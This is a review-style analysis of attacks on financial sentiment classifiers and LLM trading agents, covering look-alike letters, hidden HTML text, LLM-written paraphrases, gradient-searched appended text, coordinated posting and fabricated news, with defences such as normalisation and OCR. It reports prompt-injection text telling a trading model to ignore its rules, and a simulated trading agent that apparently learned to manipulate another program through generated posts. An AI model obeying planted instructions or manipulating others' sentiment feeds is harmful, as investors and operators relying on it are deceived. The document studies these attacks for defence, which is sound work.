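The attacker can't be sure of causing a loss. A missed or mistaken trade sometimes improves the return by luck, as with Nvidia on 29 February. Look-alike letters changed the return by an average of 4.46 points, ignoring direction. The mean change was −3.67 points, which implies that gains made up about 9% of the total movement. Hidden text lowered the return in 77.3% of runs and apparently made little or no difference in most of the others.

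The average losses are surprisingly large. Headlines added 11.3 points to the return over 14 months, yet losing one company's headlines for one day lowered the return by 3.67 points on average, about a third of that benefit. This suggests the simulated system is very sensitive to individual trades, because an early change affects how much money is available for later ones. The two attacks also had the same worst case, on a day near the start of the test, probably because both changed the same trade. Rizvani and colleagues don't compare the attacks with harmless disruptions, such as a random missing headline. That comparison would help separate the attacks' effect from this sensitivity.

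The results are good evidence that invisible edits can change trades, but weak evidence about how much a real fund would lose. Rizvani and colleagues acknowledge that other trading systems may behave differently. They also point out that an operator might not notice the attack, because the system usually stays profitable, with a return of about 1.5% even in the worst case.

### Other models and practitioners' views

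Rizvani and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine other language models, using versions from 2025 or earlier. The last two columns of the table give the average size of the change in return, whether up or down.

| Model | Headlines matched, before and after look-alike letters | Sentiment reversed by hidden text | Change in return, look-alike letters (points) | Change in return, hidden text (points) |
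|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% → 88.4% | 40.0% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% → 50.0% | 43.0% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| o3 Pro | 95.0% → 46.4% | 86.4% | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% → 36.0% | 45.0% | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 4o-mini-high | 94.4% → 35.7% | 80.7% | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 4o-mini | 89.4% → 14.1% | 46.0% | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.3% → 12.1% | 86.0% | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| FinGPT | 93.2% → 12.8% | 84.0% | 4.0 | 4.1 |
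| FinLLaMA | 90.9% → 11.2% | 85.0% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| FinBERT | 90.0% → 0.9% | 65.6% | 4.5 | 3.2 |

OpenAI's o3 resisted look-alike letters best. Rizvani and colleagues think its ability to reason let it recognise and correct the Cyrillic letters. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because o3 Pro is also a reasoning model and its matching rate fell by 49 points.

The hidden-text results are harder to interpret. The attack reversed o3 Pro's labels almost twice as often as 4o-mini's, but changed o3 Pro's returns less. The instructions told the models that headlines might contain HTML but didn't tell them to ignore text that a reader wouldn't see, so a clearer instruction might have helped.

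Without an attack, the system returned 16.8% with the more resistant o3 and 19.2% with FinBERT. On these figures, switching to o3 solely to protect against a one-day look-alike attack would pay off only if the chance of such an attack during the 14 months were above roughly 75%.

Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 people working in financial technology, out of 83 invited, to find out whether the scenario was realistic. Nineteen said that using AI for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading was at least somewhat common in their industry. Twenty-four thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause a wrong trade. The sample is small and the researchers chose whom to contact, so the survey shows only that some practitioners take the risk seriously. It doesn't measure how often such attacks happen.

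Sixteen of the 27 said data providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare their news. An altered headline would then have to get through the provider's processing, and Rizvani and colleagues don't know what cleaning providers do. Firms that collect news from the web themselves may be more exposed. Three popular collection tools, Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio, keep hidden text by default. A fourth, newspaper3k, removes some of it, but none of the four converts look-alike letters.

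*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that look-alike letters and invisible characters also survived delivery by text message, and that the messages looked normal on Android phones and iPhones.

### Earlier attacks on spelling and character codes

Visible misspellings exploit the same weakness in tokenisers. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepWordBug, an attack that finds the words that most affect the classifier's output and misspells them, for example by changing "heart" to "herat". The classifier then treats them as unknown words.

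The attack reduced an LSTM's accuracy on Amazon reviews with two labels from 95.5% to 36.2%. Misspelling random words reduced it only to 93.9%, so the choice of words mattered far more than the number of mistakes. But the attack could make up to 30 edits in reviews averaging 83 words, and people would notice that many.

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) added, removed, replaced or swapped letters inside words. They left the first and last letters alone because people can usually still read words altered this way. A single well-chosen edit per sentence reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two reduced it to 24.6%. In a small check, human readers assigned the original sentiment to 48 of 50 altered reviews and 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

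BERT was more vulnerable than an LSTM that treated every misspelling as the same unknown word. BERT splits different misspellings into different pieces, which gives the attacker more possible inputs to try. The LSTM's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6% after one edit. Pruthi and colleagues tried every allowed edit until one worked, so their figures apply to an attacker who can query the model many times.

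Boucher and colleagues used changes that readers would not notice to attack a DistilBERT model that sorts text into six emotions. With no more than five changes per text, they obtained the label they wanted in up to 79.2% of attempts. Some of these attempts would have succeeded without any changes, because they aimed for each of the six labels and the model would normally have given one of them already. Invisible characters had no effect on this model, perhaps because its tokeniser ignored them, although they disrupted a translation model.

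Unlike these attacks, hidden HTML text such as "Losses and layoffs" consists of ordinary words with ordinary tokens, which the classifier correctly classifies as negative. The error comes from including words that no reader of the headline would see, so a better tokeniser wouldn't help.

### Cleaning the text before classification

#### Converting look-alike letters

Unicode has standard procedures, called normalisation, for converting equivalent characters to a single form. A table in *Stringalign* (2026) shows that they can merge two ways of encoding "Å" or turn ornamental "𝔗" into plain "T". But Unicode treats the Cyrillic "а" as a separate letter from the Latin "a", so normalisation leaves it unchanged. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), look-alike attacks on a detector of AI-written text succeeded 41% of the time both before and after normalisation.

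Defenders therefore need a table of look-alikes, and they can start from two lists that Unicode publishes. Rizvani and colleagues built a cleaner that reverses the substitutions. It stopped every look-alike attack they tried, in less than a tenth of a second per headline, but the test was easy because the cleaner's table contained exactly the letters that the attack used. An adaptive attacker could use a character outside the table, such as the vertical bar in "Goog|e". Converting every bar to an "l" would damage genuine headlines that use bars as separators.

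Converting letters blindly also damages text in other languages. The Russian word "рост" means "growth", which matters in a financial headline. Replacing its first three letters with Latin ones produces "pocт", which a Russian classifier may not recognise.

A safer rule would convert letters only in words that mix alphabets, but it would miss an attack that writes Exxon Mobil's stock symbol, XOM, entirely in Cyrillic letters. Some people also mix alphabets by accident. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* counts 359 cases of look-alike characters in its test material, and an alarm based on mixed alphabets could wrongly flag such writing as an attack.

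Some cleaners, including the one in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), also remove accents. In French this would turn "marché" (market) into "marche" (a walk or a step). In the same experiments, cleaning text only when using the classifier worked better. Cleaning the training data too removed altered examples that the model could have learned from.

#### Removing text that is not displayed

Deleting all invisible characters is simple, but some have legitimate uses. One keeps neighbouring letters from joining, which matters in Persian, and others control the direction of Arabic and Hebrew text. Another, used in informal posts, combines some emoji, such as a heart and a flame into a burning heart. Deleting it leaves two separate emoji, which might affect the sentiment score.

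Hidden HTML needs a different filter. Rizvani and colleagues warn that some standard methods remove text marked as not displayed but miss text that an attacker hides by setting the font size to zero or making the colour almost match the background.

A more general defence renders the text as an image and reads it back with optical character recognition (OCR), so the classifier gets only the visible text. Boucher and colleagues tested this on their translation attacks. It stopped all the attacks using invisible characters and most of those using look-alikes, but it lowered the translation score on ordinary text by 6.2% because OCR makes mistakes. Small print, unusual fonts and emoji could cause more errors in social media posts.

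#### Correcting spelling

Pruthi and colleagues put a word-recognition model in front of the classifier. The model predicts each intended word from the written word's first and last letters, the unordered letters between them and the surrounding sentence. If it can't identify a word, it can leave the word unchanged, pass it to a second model trained on more text, or replace it with a neutral word such as "a".

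The neutral replacement worked best. With one adversarial edit, it raised BERT's accuracy from 45.8% to 75.0%, while an ordinary spelling checker raised it to 67.0%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 90.3% to 88.3%. The second model misrecognized fewer words (6.9%, compared with 10.6%), but accuracy under attack was lower, at 73.0%. Replacing every unknown word with the same neutral one leaves the attacker fewer ways to change the classifier's input, which mattered more than correcting every word.

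On another task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, the neutral replacement lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0% to 84.0%, partly because it changed correctly spelled names. That would be a serious problem for headlines, where the company's name matters. The replacement could also erase slang such as "HODL", originally a misspelling of "hold", which retail investors use to say they refuse to sell. Replacing it with "a" would remove the opinion.

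Spelling correction is also a poor defence against both headline attacks. Tools that look for words missing from a dictionary can miss look-alike errors, according to *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text*. The phrase "losses and layoffs" has no spelling mistakes to correct.

### Would several models disagree?

Hidden text is hard to flag with ensemble disagreement because every model can receive the same misleading words. FinGPT, FinLLaMA and Gemini Pro 1.5 reversed their labels on 84%, 85% and 86% of headlines. If these figures refer to the same set of headlines, all three must have reversed together on at least 55% of them. An ensemble of the three would then often agree on the wrong label, so its variance would stay low. Checking confidence might not help either, since o3's average confidence rose by 0.31 after the attack.

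A more varied ensemble would do better. Hidden text reversed only 40% of o3's labels, so o3 and FinGPT must have reacted differently on at least 44% of headlines. But Rizvani and colleagues don't report how often the models disagreed on unaltered headlines, so we can't calculate a false positive rate or tell how useful disagreement would be for flagging attacks.

Comparing which company each model recognised could help flag headlines with look-alike letters, since o3 matched 88.4% of the altered headlines and FinBERT only 0.9%. Sentiment scores barely changed, so comparing them would reveal little. However, an ensemble of FinBERT, FinGPT and FinLLaMA would often agree that the headline was about no company, and the system would discard it.

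Character-level attacks often work on more than one model, but not on all. Gao and colleagues found that misspellings designed for one LSTM reduced the accuracy of others from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025) tested safety filters on seven open models. Average attack success rates ranged from 18.5% to 85.5%, and model size did not explain the differences. The correlation between models was moderate, at 0.43.

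Adding more classifiers helps little if they all get their text from the same web-collection tool. A more direct check is to run one classifier twice, on the original HTML and on the text a reader sees. Look-alike letters would make the company match differ between the altered and cleaned versions for eight of the nine Nvidia headlines from 1 August. Hidden text would make the sentiment scores differ widely for all nine. The classifier should nearly always give the same answer for both versions of an ordinary headline, so false alarms would come mainly from cleaning errors.

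The check also requires the operator to keep both versions, which Rizvani and colleagues recommend for investigating attacks afterwards. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that none of the studies they reviewed on data inputs, including ones with fabricated news, recorded the inputs behind each decision. Without such a record, an operator who suspects that a headline was altered may be unable to find the trades it affected.

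## Paraphrases by a language model against financial classifiers

Cleaning software can convert look-alike letters and delete hidden text, but a reworded sentence contains neither. A language model can write dozens of fluent versions of a sentence in seconds, and an attacker can keep whichever one the classifier gets wrong.

*Sentiment Spin* (2023) used GPT-3 in this way against dictionary methods. The attack succeeded on nearly 99% of the negative sentences in Financial PhraseBank, a collection of financial news sentences that people labelled by sentiment. Word lists are an easy target, since a paraphrase only has to avoid the listed words. In *Battle of Transformers* (2024, published in the *Journal of Banking & Finance* in 2026), Turetken and Leippold attacked FinBERT and FinGPT, which take the whole sentence into account. FinGPT is an open language model adapted to several financial tasks.

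### How the attack chooses a paraphrase

A review of the journal version by tommijohnsen, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, describes the procedure and gives the main results. For each sentence, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases that are supposed to keep the meaning and the facts. The program then gives each paraphrase a score:

score = similarity to the original according to GPT-4o / similarity to the original according to the victim

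Each similarity here compares the embeddings of whole sentences rather than single words. Suppose one paraphrase has a similarity of 0.96 for GPT-4o and 0.95 for FinBERT. Its score is 0.96 / 0.95, or 1.01, and FinBERT will probably give it the same label as the original. Another paraphrase has similarities of 0.94 and 0.60, so its score is 1.57. This one is more likely to flip the label, because GPT-4o represents it as nearly the same sentence as the original and FinBERT represents it as a rather different one. GPT-4o also checks that the sentiment has not changed. The attack tries only the top three candidates for each sentence, because trying more added very little.

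Turetken and Leippold call the attack white-box, while tommijohnsen calls it black-box because it needs no gradients. It does need the victim model's embeddings, which anyone can get from FinBERT or FinGPT by downloading the model. A commercial chatbot normally returns only its answer, so an attacker would have to choose paraphrases with a surrogate model. The attack doesn't need the correct label, according to Can Türetken's master's thesis, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization* (2024), from which the paper developed. An attacker can therefore use it on unlabelled sentences.

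### How often the labels changed

On Financial PhraseBank, the paraphrases reduced FinBERT's accuracy from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%. FinBERT had been trained on this collection, so the attack worked even on sentences the model had seen in their original wording. The paraphrases changed labels more often on two collections that were new to the models.

| Test sentences | FinBERT labels changed | FinGPT labels changed |
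|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | 30% | 22% |
| Twitter Financial News Sentiment | 54% | Low forties |
| SEntFiN (financial news) | 50% | Low forties |

The original label may have been wrong, so a changed label is not always a new mistake. *tripping up sentiment indicators*, by klementoninvesting, reports that on average roughly 40% of FinGPT's labels changed and its accuracy fell by about 20%. If both figures are shares of all sentences, at least a quarter of the labels that changed must have been wrong to begin with. The flip rates on unfamiliar text therefore show how unstable the labels are but overstate the loss of accuracy.

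In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) repeated the attack on FinBERT with 185 PhraseBank sentences that all the annotators had agreed on and FinBERT had labelled correctly. The attack flipped about 11% of the labels with four paraphrases per sentence, about 31% with 25 (close to the original result), and about 39% with every usable paraphrase (typically 35). The paper also reports a correlation over 184 sentences that flipped, which is hard to reconcile with 39% of 185, so these figures need some caution. But the rate clearly rises with the number of attempts, so a failed search is weak evidence that a sentence is safe.

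They also worked out which sentences are most at risk. Let γ be a sentence's distance from FinBERT's decision boundary. Let η be the largest change in meaning the attacker will accept, measured by a separate embedding model, and let √Σ be how far FinBERT's score can move for each unit of that change. In a simplified linear model, a paraphrase can flip the label if

γ / √Σ < η

A sentence is therefore vulnerable if it lies close to the boundary, or if FinBERT's output changes a lot under rewordings that the other model scores as minor. The ratio predicted, with an AUC of 0.91, which sentences had a successful paraphrase within a typical budget. It was much worse at predicting how many would flip, since the linear model put the total at 97%. An operator could use the ratio to find fragile sentences, but not to tell whether anyone had tampered with them.

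### Three weaknesses

Turetken and Leippold looked at the successful paraphrases and found three recurring problems.

An attacker could remove the word that shows the direction of a change and leave the numbers. Both models rely on the word "rose" in "Operating profit rose to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million". The paraphrase "From EUR 515 million, operating profit reached EUR 566 million" reports the same increase, but a model has to compare the two numbers to find it.

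FinBERT labels a sentence positive if it says a company "narrowed its net loss" but negative if it says the net loss "fell", although both are good news. This is apparently because "fell" usually appears in bad news.

A single word can trigger the wrong label. A forecast that sales will be between EUR 950 million and EUR 1 billion is neutral. If the forecast is for sales "to fall between" those figures, FinBERT labels it negative, although "fall" here only gives the range.

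Cioboata and Bildea (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, tested for the opposite error, in which a classifier keeps its label when the meaning changes. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash replace a key term in 317 financial sentences with its opposite, such as "profit" with "loss" or "revenue" with "cost", and leave the rest unchanged. FinBERT kept its original label for 288 of them (90.85%). For example, it labelled both "earnings dropped" and "losses dropped" negative.

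Cioboata and Bildea's altered sentences differ in meaning from the originals and should usually get a different label, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The 90.85% probably overstates the error rate, because they count every unchanged label as a mistake. Swapping one term does not always reverse the sentiment of a whole sentence, and four of the originals were neutral.

Still, their printed examples fit the same explanation as Turetken and Leippold's. FinBERT behaves as if it were roughly adding up good and bad words. "Losses" and "dropped" both sound bad, so it labels "losses dropped" negative. It labels "operating cost rose" positive, perhaps because "rose" outweighs the fairly neutral "cost". FinBERT correctly labelled "operating loss grew" negative, but a strong enough association with "loss" would produce that answer too. FinBERT was supposed to improve on word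 counting, but it seems to make some of the same mistakes on sentences like these.

### How FinBERT and FinGPT fail differently

FinGPT's most common error under attack was changing a positive label to neutral. This happened to 35% of its positive labels on the Twitter collection and 36% on SEntFiN, while changes from positive to negative stayed below 11% on all three collections. FinBERT also switched often between positive and neutral, but its rate of positive-to-negative changes was above 20% on Financial PhraseBank. The results in Türetken's thesis are consistent with this difference, with a mean absolute error of up to 0.67 for FinBERT and up to 0.48 for FinGPT. If the labels are scored as −1, 0 and 1, a change from positive to negative adds twice as much to this error as a change from positive to neutral.

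The difference matters to anyone who uses the labels. Suppose an index subtracts the number of negative texts from the number of positive ones, and an attack changes 30 positive labels. The index falls by 30 if they become neutral and by 60 if they become negative. In a trading system, a neutral label may mean a missed trade, but a reversed label can mean a bet in the wrong direction. For this reason, tommijohnsen argues that the gap between the two models is wider than their flip rates suggest. However, a drift towards neutral may be harder to notice, since much ordinary financial text is neutral.

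Turetken and Leippold suggest several defences, including ensembles of models with different architectures. Their flip rates can't show how well an ensemble would do, because the attack chooses each paraphrase for one victim model. A paraphrase that flips FinBERT's label might not flip FinGPT's.

Some doubt that outsiders could use the attack. Hedge funds mostly get their text from official news feeds, as klementoninvesting points out, so an attacker would have to break into the feed. But a company writes its own press releases, as tommijohnsen notes, and could test the wording on FinBERT before publishing them. It would want bad news to look neutral or good, whereas the most common change in FinGPT makes good news look neutral, so the overall flip rates probably overstate what a company could gain.

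### Who checked that the sentiment was the same?

In this attack, GPT-4o writes the paraphrases, supplies one of the two similarity scores and checks that each paraphrase keeps the original sentiment. If GPT-4o approves a paraphrase that changes the sentiment, a classifier that correctly changes its label will appear to have been fooled.

The scoring makes such errors more likely to matter. Among 25 paraphrases, one or two might change the message, for instance by leaving out the comparison with last year. A good classifier should represent these as less similar to the original, which would raise their scores and put them near the top of the attack's list. Only GPT-4o's own check could then remove them.

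Suppose GPT-4o wrongly approved a paraphrase for one sentence in ten, and FinBERT was right to change its label every time. Then 10 of the 30 percentage points in FinBERT's flip rate on PhraseBank would be correct label changes, and the true rate would be 20%, which would still be a serious weakness.

GPT-4o's sentiment labels match the human labels on 81.13% of PhraseBank sentences in FinLoRA, a benchmark for financial language models. This figure may be too low for Turetken and Leippold's experiment. FinGPT scores 99.2% there but only 86.47% in FinLoRA, so the two tests probably used different sentences or versions of FinGPT. Deciding whether two sentences have the same sentiment may also be easier than labelling each one, because a judge that mislabels both in the same way still gives the right answer.

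Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari used a small Sentence-BERT model instead to decide which paraphrases were close enough. They found a similar flip rate, which suggests that the result does not depend on GPT-4o's similarity scores alone. But embedding similarity is a poor test of sentiment, because "profit rose" and "profit fell" share a subject and half their words. Human ratings would be better evidence, especially since people judged many synonym swaps more harshly than the automatic checks did. Readers can still check the published examples. A smaller loss is good news however it is worded, so the weaknesses are real even if their frequency is uncertain.

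### ChameleonAttack

*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher success rate with a program called ChameleonAttack. Its best result is 93.4%, against FinBERT on positive tweets, and its average on Financial PhraseBank is 92.5%.

ChameleonAttack adds text after the original sentence, which it leaves unchanged. It first searches for a string of tokens that pushes the victim classifier towards the wrong answer. Trying every combination would take far too long, so it starts with a mixture of possible tokens at each position, such as 60% of one word and 40% of another. It uses the victim's gradients to adjust these proportions gradually, then narrows each mixture to a single token. The result is usually gibberish, so a language model called T5 then rewrites it as fluent text.

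| Version of the attack on FinBERT, PhraseBank | Success rate | Naturalness (1–5) | Similarity to the original (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 92.5% | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| Without the rewriting stage | 93.1% | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| Random search instead of gradients | 12.3% | 3.9 | 0.65 |

The search accounts for most of the attack's success, since adding fluent text without it succeeds only 12.3% of the time. A filter for improbable wording lowers the fluent version's success rate only to 88.0%.

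The test of meaning is less convincing, because a language model rated naturalness and the similarity score compares embeddings. Neither measures whether the sentiment is the same. If someone adds a fluent sentence about strong prospects to a report of falling earnings, a human reader might change the label too. The 92.5% therefore shows that added text can control FinBERT's label, but not how often the new label is wrong, and it isn't comparable with the 30% for paraphrases.

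The comparison with older attacks also looks doubtful. TextFooler succeeded only 7.0% of the time against FinBERT in this experiment, although it had flipped most of BERT's correct labels on film reviews. The difference in data may explain part of the gap, but Liu, Li and colleagues may also have run TextFooler under much tighter limits.

### Do large general models resist better?

Replacing FinBERT with a large general model is an obvious remedy, and tommijohnsen argues that such models understand financial text while FinBERT only matches patterns. Turetken and Leippold's experiment can't settle this because GPT-4o decides which paraphrases keep the sentiment. Any paraphrase that GPT-4o misjudged would probably be dropped or counted as FinBERT's error. The published examples suggest that GPT-4o handles shrinking losses better than FinBERT, but they don't show how often GPT-4o makes mistakes.

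Higher accuracy on ordinary text would not settle the question either, and the evidence that GPT-4o is more accurate than specialised financial models is mixed. *Quantifying Semantic Shift in Financial NLP* (2025) cites work in which GPT-4o, with carefully written instructions, outperformed FinBERT on financial news. But in FinLoRA's tests, the specialised FinGPT beat GPT-4o on PhraseBank and on FiQA, another collection of financial texts (81.09% to 72.34%).

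*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) tested BERT, RoBERTa and Flan-T5 against adversarial attacks. TextFooler succeeded 93.75% of the time against BERT, but neither it nor BERT-Attack ever succeeded against RoBERTa or Flan-T5. However, BERT was a poor classifier even before the attack, which reduced its accuracy from 48% to 3%. The success rates of exactly 0% are also suspicious. They could result from a fault in the attack, or from a classifier that gives every text the same label, since no edit would change its answer. RoBERTa is also about the same size as BERT, so even a sound result would be weak evidence about large general models.

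General models vary in how well they resist other attacks. Liu, Li and colleagues tested ChameleonAttack on stock-prediction programs built on small general models. The accuracy of one, FinRobot, fell from 0.89 to 0.36 with Qwen3 8B and from 0.77 to 0.30 with Llama 3.1 8B. Both models have about eight billion parameters, over 70 times as many as FinBERT, so size alone gave little protection against an attacker with full access. In the hidden-text attack by Rizvani and colleagues, four of the six OpenAI models reversed fewer labels than FinBERT, and two reversed more.

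Neither experiment used paraphrases, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models probably make fewer of the mistakes that Turetken and Leippold describe, since they can easily compare two numbers or recognise a smaller loss as good news. In a fair test, people rather than a competing model would approve the paraphrases. *Measuring LLMs sensitivity to paraphrased opinion prompt* used this design to check whether five large models answer consistently, with 200 opinion questions and five human-validated paraphrases of each. The same design would work for financial sentences, and also running FinBERT on them would show how much a larger model helps.

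## Extra posts and coordinated posting in sentiment feeds

Many systems combine all the social media posts about a stock into one score or forecast. An attacker usually can't edit other people's posts, but can try to change the result by adding a post that the model misclassifies, or enough ordinary posts to outweigh the others.

### One quote tweet with one word changed

In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to fool models that use tweets and past prices to predict whether a stock will rise or fall. Their attacker picks a genuine tweet about a company, replaces one word with a near-synonym and posts the result as a quote tweet, which is a repost with new text attached. The copy is so close to the original that it will probably pass any filter that selects relevant tweets for the model.

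In one example, a tweet about the mining company BHP says that details are "expected to be filled in on Tuesday". The copy replaces "filled" with "exercised", which is bad English but hardly alters the news. Adding the copy changed one model's forecast from up to down.

The program has to choose a tweet, a word in it and a replacement. Like ChameleonAttack, it uses the victim model's gradients to adjust a blend of the possible choices before picking definite ones, so it needs full access to the model. One version of the search adjusts all the choices together, and another alternates between choosing the word and choosing its replacement.

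Xie and colleagues tested the attack on 10,824 examples covering 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. They attacked only forecasts that were originally correct. The table gives the share of forecasts that changed after one extra tweet with one altered word.

| Victim model | Random change | Joint search | Alternating search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
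| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

Random changes were surprisingly effective against FinLSTM, so much of the attack's success against that model may come from adding almost any extra tweet. Forecasts that change this easily were probably close to the decision boundary, which would be unsurprising because Xie and colleagues put the best accuracy for this kind of forecast at only about 60%.

The attack on Stocknet worked much better when the altered tweet replaced the original than when both were in the feed and the model still received the original wording. Altering more tweets and more words made the attack only slightly more effective.

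Xie and colleagues also simulated an investor who started with $10,000 and followed Stocknet's forecasts for about two years. The portfolio ended at 75% of its starting value without the attack and at 43% with it, an extra loss of $3,200. But few investors would keep using a strategy that loses a quarter of their money without any attack, so the simulation is weak evidence of how much an attack would cost a profitable fund.

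### How many posts it takes to move an average

An attacker who can post often enough doesn't need to fool a classifier at all. Suppose 200 posts about a company have an average sentiment of +0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1, and someone adds 20 posts that each score −0.90:

new average = (200 × 0.10 + 20 × (−0.90)) / 220 = 2 / 220 ≈ +0.01

The new posts make up only 9% of the feed but remove about nine tenths of its positive score. Another three would make the average negative. In general, adding k posts with score s to N posts with average a changes the average by

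k / (N + k) × (s − a)

A small group can have a large effect because opinions in an ordinary feed mostly cancel out, leaving an average close to zero, while the attacker's posts all push in the same direction.

The classifier labels all 220 posts correctly, so a more accurate one wouldn't help. Ensemble disagreement wouldn't help either, because good classifiers would all label the new posts negative.

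Using the median would make the score harder to move. Adding 20 posts at the bottom of the ranking shifts the midpoint by only ten of the original posts, and posts near the midpoint usually have similar scores. But the median loses a lot of information when the classifier returns only three labels. If most posts are neutral every day, for example, the median is always neutral.

#### Weighting by upvotes and comments

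The ECB's Reddit index, which uses labels from ChatGPT, weights each post based on the logarithm of its upvotes plus comments. This weighting offers less protection if the attacker can also get upvotes and comments.

Suppose a post's weight is ln(1 + upvotes + comments), and each of the 200 genuine posts has 50 upvotes and comments in total. Each genuine post then has a weight of 3.93.

| Upvotes and comments on each of the 20 new posts | Weight of each new post | Weighted average of the feed |
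|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.10 |
| 10 | 2.40 | +0.04 |
| 39 | 3.69 | +0.01 |

Twenty accounts could produce the last row on their own if each upvoted all 20 posts and commented on the 19 it didn't write. Weighting therefore protects against posts that nobody notices, but not against a group whose members promote one another's posts.

The logarithm also lets small posts gain influence with little engagement. A post with 10,000 upvotes and comments gets a weight of 9.21, only 2.3 times that of a post with 50. Four posts with ten each would together outweigh the post with 10,000.

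Wagner and Metzler count comments but don't analyse their content, so a post could gain weight from a long thread of people explaining why it is wrong.

The index also uses z-scores rather than an average, so an attack has to be large relative to the usual variation. If the standard deviation of the negative total were 200, an attacker would need about 83 extra negative posts with ten upvotes and comments each to lower that day's index by 1. Smoothing over seven days would reduce the effect to about 0.14. The index uses roughly 1,000 posts on an average day, so 83 similar posts might be noticed.

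A narrower index would be easier to move. Wagner and Metzler point out that their method can also track a single security, and a small company might get only a handful of posts a day.

Removing duplicates gives some protection. In an early version that classified only titles, Wagner and Metzler kept only the latest post when an author repeated a title in the same Reddit community. This rule removes one account's repeated posts, but not the same title posted by 20 accounts.

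### Does it pay to move sentiment?

Research by ESMA suggests why someone might try to sway a sentiment feed with extra or coordinated posts. Its October 2026 analysis found that retail investors realise gains when social media sentiment is positive. When opinions diverge, they realise losses and buy more than they sell. A 2024 ESMA study found a correlation between social media activity and very short-term stock returns. Neither result proves that posts cause trades, since good company news could improve both the mood online and the share price.

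ESMA also reports that US complaints about "ramp-and-dump" schemes rose by 300% in 2025, though complaints can rise because more victims come forward. In these schemes, fraudsters advertise fake investment groups on social media, move victims into private chats, push up the price of a thinly traded stock and sell their own shares. The schemes mainly target people rather than classifiers, but they show that people already organise campaigns to move stock prices. A sentiment index could pick up any public posts from these campaigns.

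#### A trading program that also posts

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) simulated a program that can both trade and post. It learns by trial and error, and its only reward is the percentage change in its portfolio's value. About every 30 seconds, it chooses how many shares to buy or sell and a number from −1 to 1, without being told what either choice means. The software converts the number into a phrase such as "extremely negative", and a small language model, Llama 3.2, writes a post with that sentiment.

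A second program trades on the posts. About once a minute, it classifies a sample of them with RoBERTa, adds up the confidence scores for each label, and trades on the label with the highest total. If the totals are 4.2 for positive and 3.8 for negative, one more negative post with a confidence of 0.95 reverses the decision.

Both programs traded in a simulated market that replayed real Nasdaq orders for nine securities on five days. The first program could post in 180 trials and could not in another 180. Posting raised its average profit by 50%, from about $533 to $803 per security per day, and increased the second program's average loss by 14%. Byrd concludes that the first program learned to manipulate the second.

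The second program lost only about $2.50 more per day, so very little of the first program's extra $270 can have come directly from it. The second program's trades might have moved prices and helped the first profit from other orders, but the gain could also be luck. Profits typically varied by one or two thousand dollars between trials. If the trials were independent, the $270 difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors, and researchers usually want at least two. Profits rose for seven of the nine securities, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

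Byrd used the same securities and days in both sets of trials, so a matched comparison might give a clearer answer. For now, the experiment offers a plausible account of how a program could start manipulating sentiment without anyone asking it to, but only weak evidence that this one did. The second program was also easy to manipulate because it could not learn to ignore unreliable posts. Byrd suggests testing one that can.

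### Invented news

If somebody invents a report that a chief executive has been arrested, a classifier that labels it negative is correct about its sentiment and agrees with a human reader, even though the reader may be deceived about the arrest. The report is therefore not an adversarial example, and success rates for invented news are not comparable with those for synonym swaps.

In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House, causing US stocks to briefly lose an estimated $136 billion in value.

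In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested whether a much weaker attacker, who can only post publicly, could mislead an automated trader. The trader, built on GPT-4o-mini, receives market data and news about a stock and decides whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares. They added one false item to the news for each of 15 US stocks and counted the attack as successful if the action or the number of shares changed. The decision stayed the same in all 150 control runs, which had no false item.

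| Content added to the news | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A specific false event | 79.1% |
| A fake panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A vague claim that sentiment has shifted | 50.7% |
| Average of the five kinds above | 61.7% |
| Instructions to the model, such as telling it to ignore its rules | 13.8% |

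The trader's rules require it to act on news, so false news works better than an instruction to break the rules. Two false items of about 30 words each, one about a chief executive's arrest and the other about a finance chief who resigned after admitting to inflated revenue, changed the decision for every stock in every run.

Wang and Saxena use "coordinated" for the third kind of content, added text that presents several sources as having reached the same view. They did not test separate posts from many accounts. The appearance of agreement was less effective than a specific false event.

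#### One post among 240

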